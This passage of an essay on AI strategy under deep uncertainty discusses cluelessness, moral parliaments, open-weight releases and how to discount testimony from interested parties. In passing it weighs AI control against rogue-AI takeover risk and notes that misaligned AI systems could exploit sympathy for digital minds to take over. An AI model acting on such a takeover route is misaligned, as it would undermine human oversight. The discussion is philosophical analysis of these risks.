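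Research may not resolve much of the uncertainty about whether a strategy helps or harms. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* considers whether economic growth in poorer countries is good for the long-term future. Another hour or decade of thought would probably shift the estimate but reduce the remaining uncertainty only a little. The post still favours studying such questions over easier ones that matter less.

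Waiting also favours some options over others, because the evidence that NTIA chose to wait for in 2024 may arrive after developers have published their models' weights. Better evidence can settle a factual reversal but not a criterion reversal, such as the dispute over whether to launch superintelligence early for the sake of people now alive.

Bostrom proposed another tool for people who are unsure of their own criterion. They imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, then do what the delegates would agree on after bargaining. For example, delegates who prioritize survival might accept slower enforcement of chip controls if delegates who prioritize liberty vote for a chip register. The method helps one uncertain person compromise, but two people who are each certain of different criteria would have to bargain with each other.

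### When nobody can know the sign

To make any of these moves, people must be able to at least estimate a strategy's effects, and some philosophers doubt that they can. Greaves's *Cluelessness* starts with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay changes other people's journeys by a few seconds, which eventually changes which children they conceive and everything those children do. These effects don't fade with time or cancel out. If a million independent effects of equal size are each as likely to be good as bad, their total will typically be hundreds of times the size of any one of them, and it could be either good or bad.

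Greaves thinks this ordinary ignorance is harmless. Nobody has more reason to expect that helping will lead to better children than to worse ones, so the two possibilities are equally probable and cancel out in the expected value. The foreseeable benefit to the old lady then decides the matter. Greaves distinguishes such simple cases from complex ones, in which treating the possibilities as equally likely makes no sense.

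Open weights are a complex case in this sense. There are specific reasons to think they help outsiders make AI safe and that they speed up dangerous AI, and there is no agreed way to weigh these reasons against each other. Simon Friederich, a philosopher at Groningen, tries to separate complex cases from milder ones by asking how sensitive the link between an act and its effects is to small changes in circumstances.

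DiGiovanni goes further than Greaves by emphasising possibilities that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, presents the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone everywhere, people need grounds to expect that an ideally informed version of themselves would find its total consequences better.
2. If their picture of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such grounds, and the two acts are incomparable.
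3. Their picture of any two acts' consequences across the cosmos is that coarse.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, considers AI control, which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. Control could make human disempowerment less likely, but it could also make companies complacent or draw people away from something better. He therefore uses ranges, in which control might change the chance that rogue AI shapes the long-term future by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points, and the chance that benevolent people do so by −0.5 to +1. He admits that he made up the figures, but argues that nobody can justify narrower ranges. He counts one strategy as better than another only if it is better under every reasonable set of estimates, and control does not meet that standard.

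He separates two conditions a strategy must meet. "Outcome robustness" means that the intended change would be good, for example that a future run by people would be better than one run by AI. "Implementation robustness" means that the strategy would bring about that change without side effects that outweigh it. A criterion reversal is always a failure of outcome robustness for people who haven't settled on a criterion. Outcome robustness can also fail for factual reasons, as when Davidson and his critics disagree about how an AI ruler would behave.

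DiGiovanni also thinks that people are biased in which possibilities they notice. A bias towards action may lead them to notice reasons why their projects help, while caution may have the opposite effect. So the arguments they know are not representative of the ones they have missed. He gives the example of campaigning for the welfare of digital minds, which could make it easier for misaligned AI systems to take over by exploiting people's sympathy.

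Critics have disputed each of the premises. Greaves and MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, don't think any reasonable set of estimates includes one in which work against AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni answers that this understates how often such work could backfire. Others argue that unknown consequences should cancel out in expectation, since nobody knows whether they will be good or bad. He replies that learning of one new possibility gives people a reason to revise their view of the rest, so the unknowns can no longer be assumed to cancel out.

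Ngo's objection seems the strongest. People never have a precise model of ordinary decisions either, and they manage. DiGiovanni responds that people understand the mechanisms behind ordinary decisions well and have a record of success with them, while people trying to improve the whole future have a record of arguments that changed the sign. AI strategy has such a record, but some of the sign changes came from learning new facts. Alexander dropped his opposition to open weights after he found out how much compute frontier models need, which suggests that people can sometimes refine a coarse model.

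DiGiovanni thinks honesty and compassion can still guide people who can't compare total consequences. He also considers "bracketing", or setting aside, the consequences about which people are clueless, which would arguably push them towards near-term causes. Someone who did this with Greenblatt's estimate might keep the 100,000 deaths a year and drop the change in takeover risk, because its direction is so uncertain. Publishing the weights would then look harmful, and the verdict would have reversed because of a rule for handling ignorance, without any change in the person's values or the forecasts. Such rules are a third source of disagreement, and they are easy to mistake for a difference in values.

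### Arguments from people who profit

When it is unclear whether a strategy helps or harms, self-interest can influence people's judgment. Karnofsky expected the competition frame to attract more support than it deserved, partly because speeding up a country's or company's AI is "lucrative, exciting" work, while urging caution is much less so. Three people in the FAR AI interviews thought the safety community was too close to the leading companies. Researchers at those companies may want their employer to win, and some have contracts that limit what they can say, in some cases for life.

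One way to discount such testimony is to ask how much likelier the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were true than if it were false. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that tracking exported chips is infeasible. If a chip maker would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise that confidence only to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

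A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. To use invented numbers, if a company has a 30% chance of admitting that tracking is feasible when it is, and a 5% chance when it isn't, the admission should raise a 50% belief in feasibility to 86%. Nvidia's reported admission deserves less weight than that because it is second-hand. Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese open models is better evidence of sincerity, since he stated it publicly and against Anthropic's commercial interest.

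This discount applies to claims that listeners must take on trust. If anyone can check the steps of an argument, its strength doesn't depend on who makes it. Vipra's point about function creep would be just as strong if a chip company made it. Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks became more credible because a government agency had tested the same model.

Supporters of a strategy can own shares that depend on its success, but opponents can also have careers and reputations that depend on the strategy being dangerous. Ngo told the FAR AI interviewer that the safety movement itself leans too far towards gathering funds and influence in companies and governments, and that outsiders distrust it as a result.

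Interests can also influence which criterion a speaker uses. A company that sells closed models has reason to talk about near-term harm, and a company that sells chips to people who run open models has reason to talk about concentrated power, though both can do so without saying anything false. A fair test is whether the speaker applies the same standard when it goes against their own interests. A chip maker that praises open weights for spreading power, for example, should also welcome more competition among chip makers.
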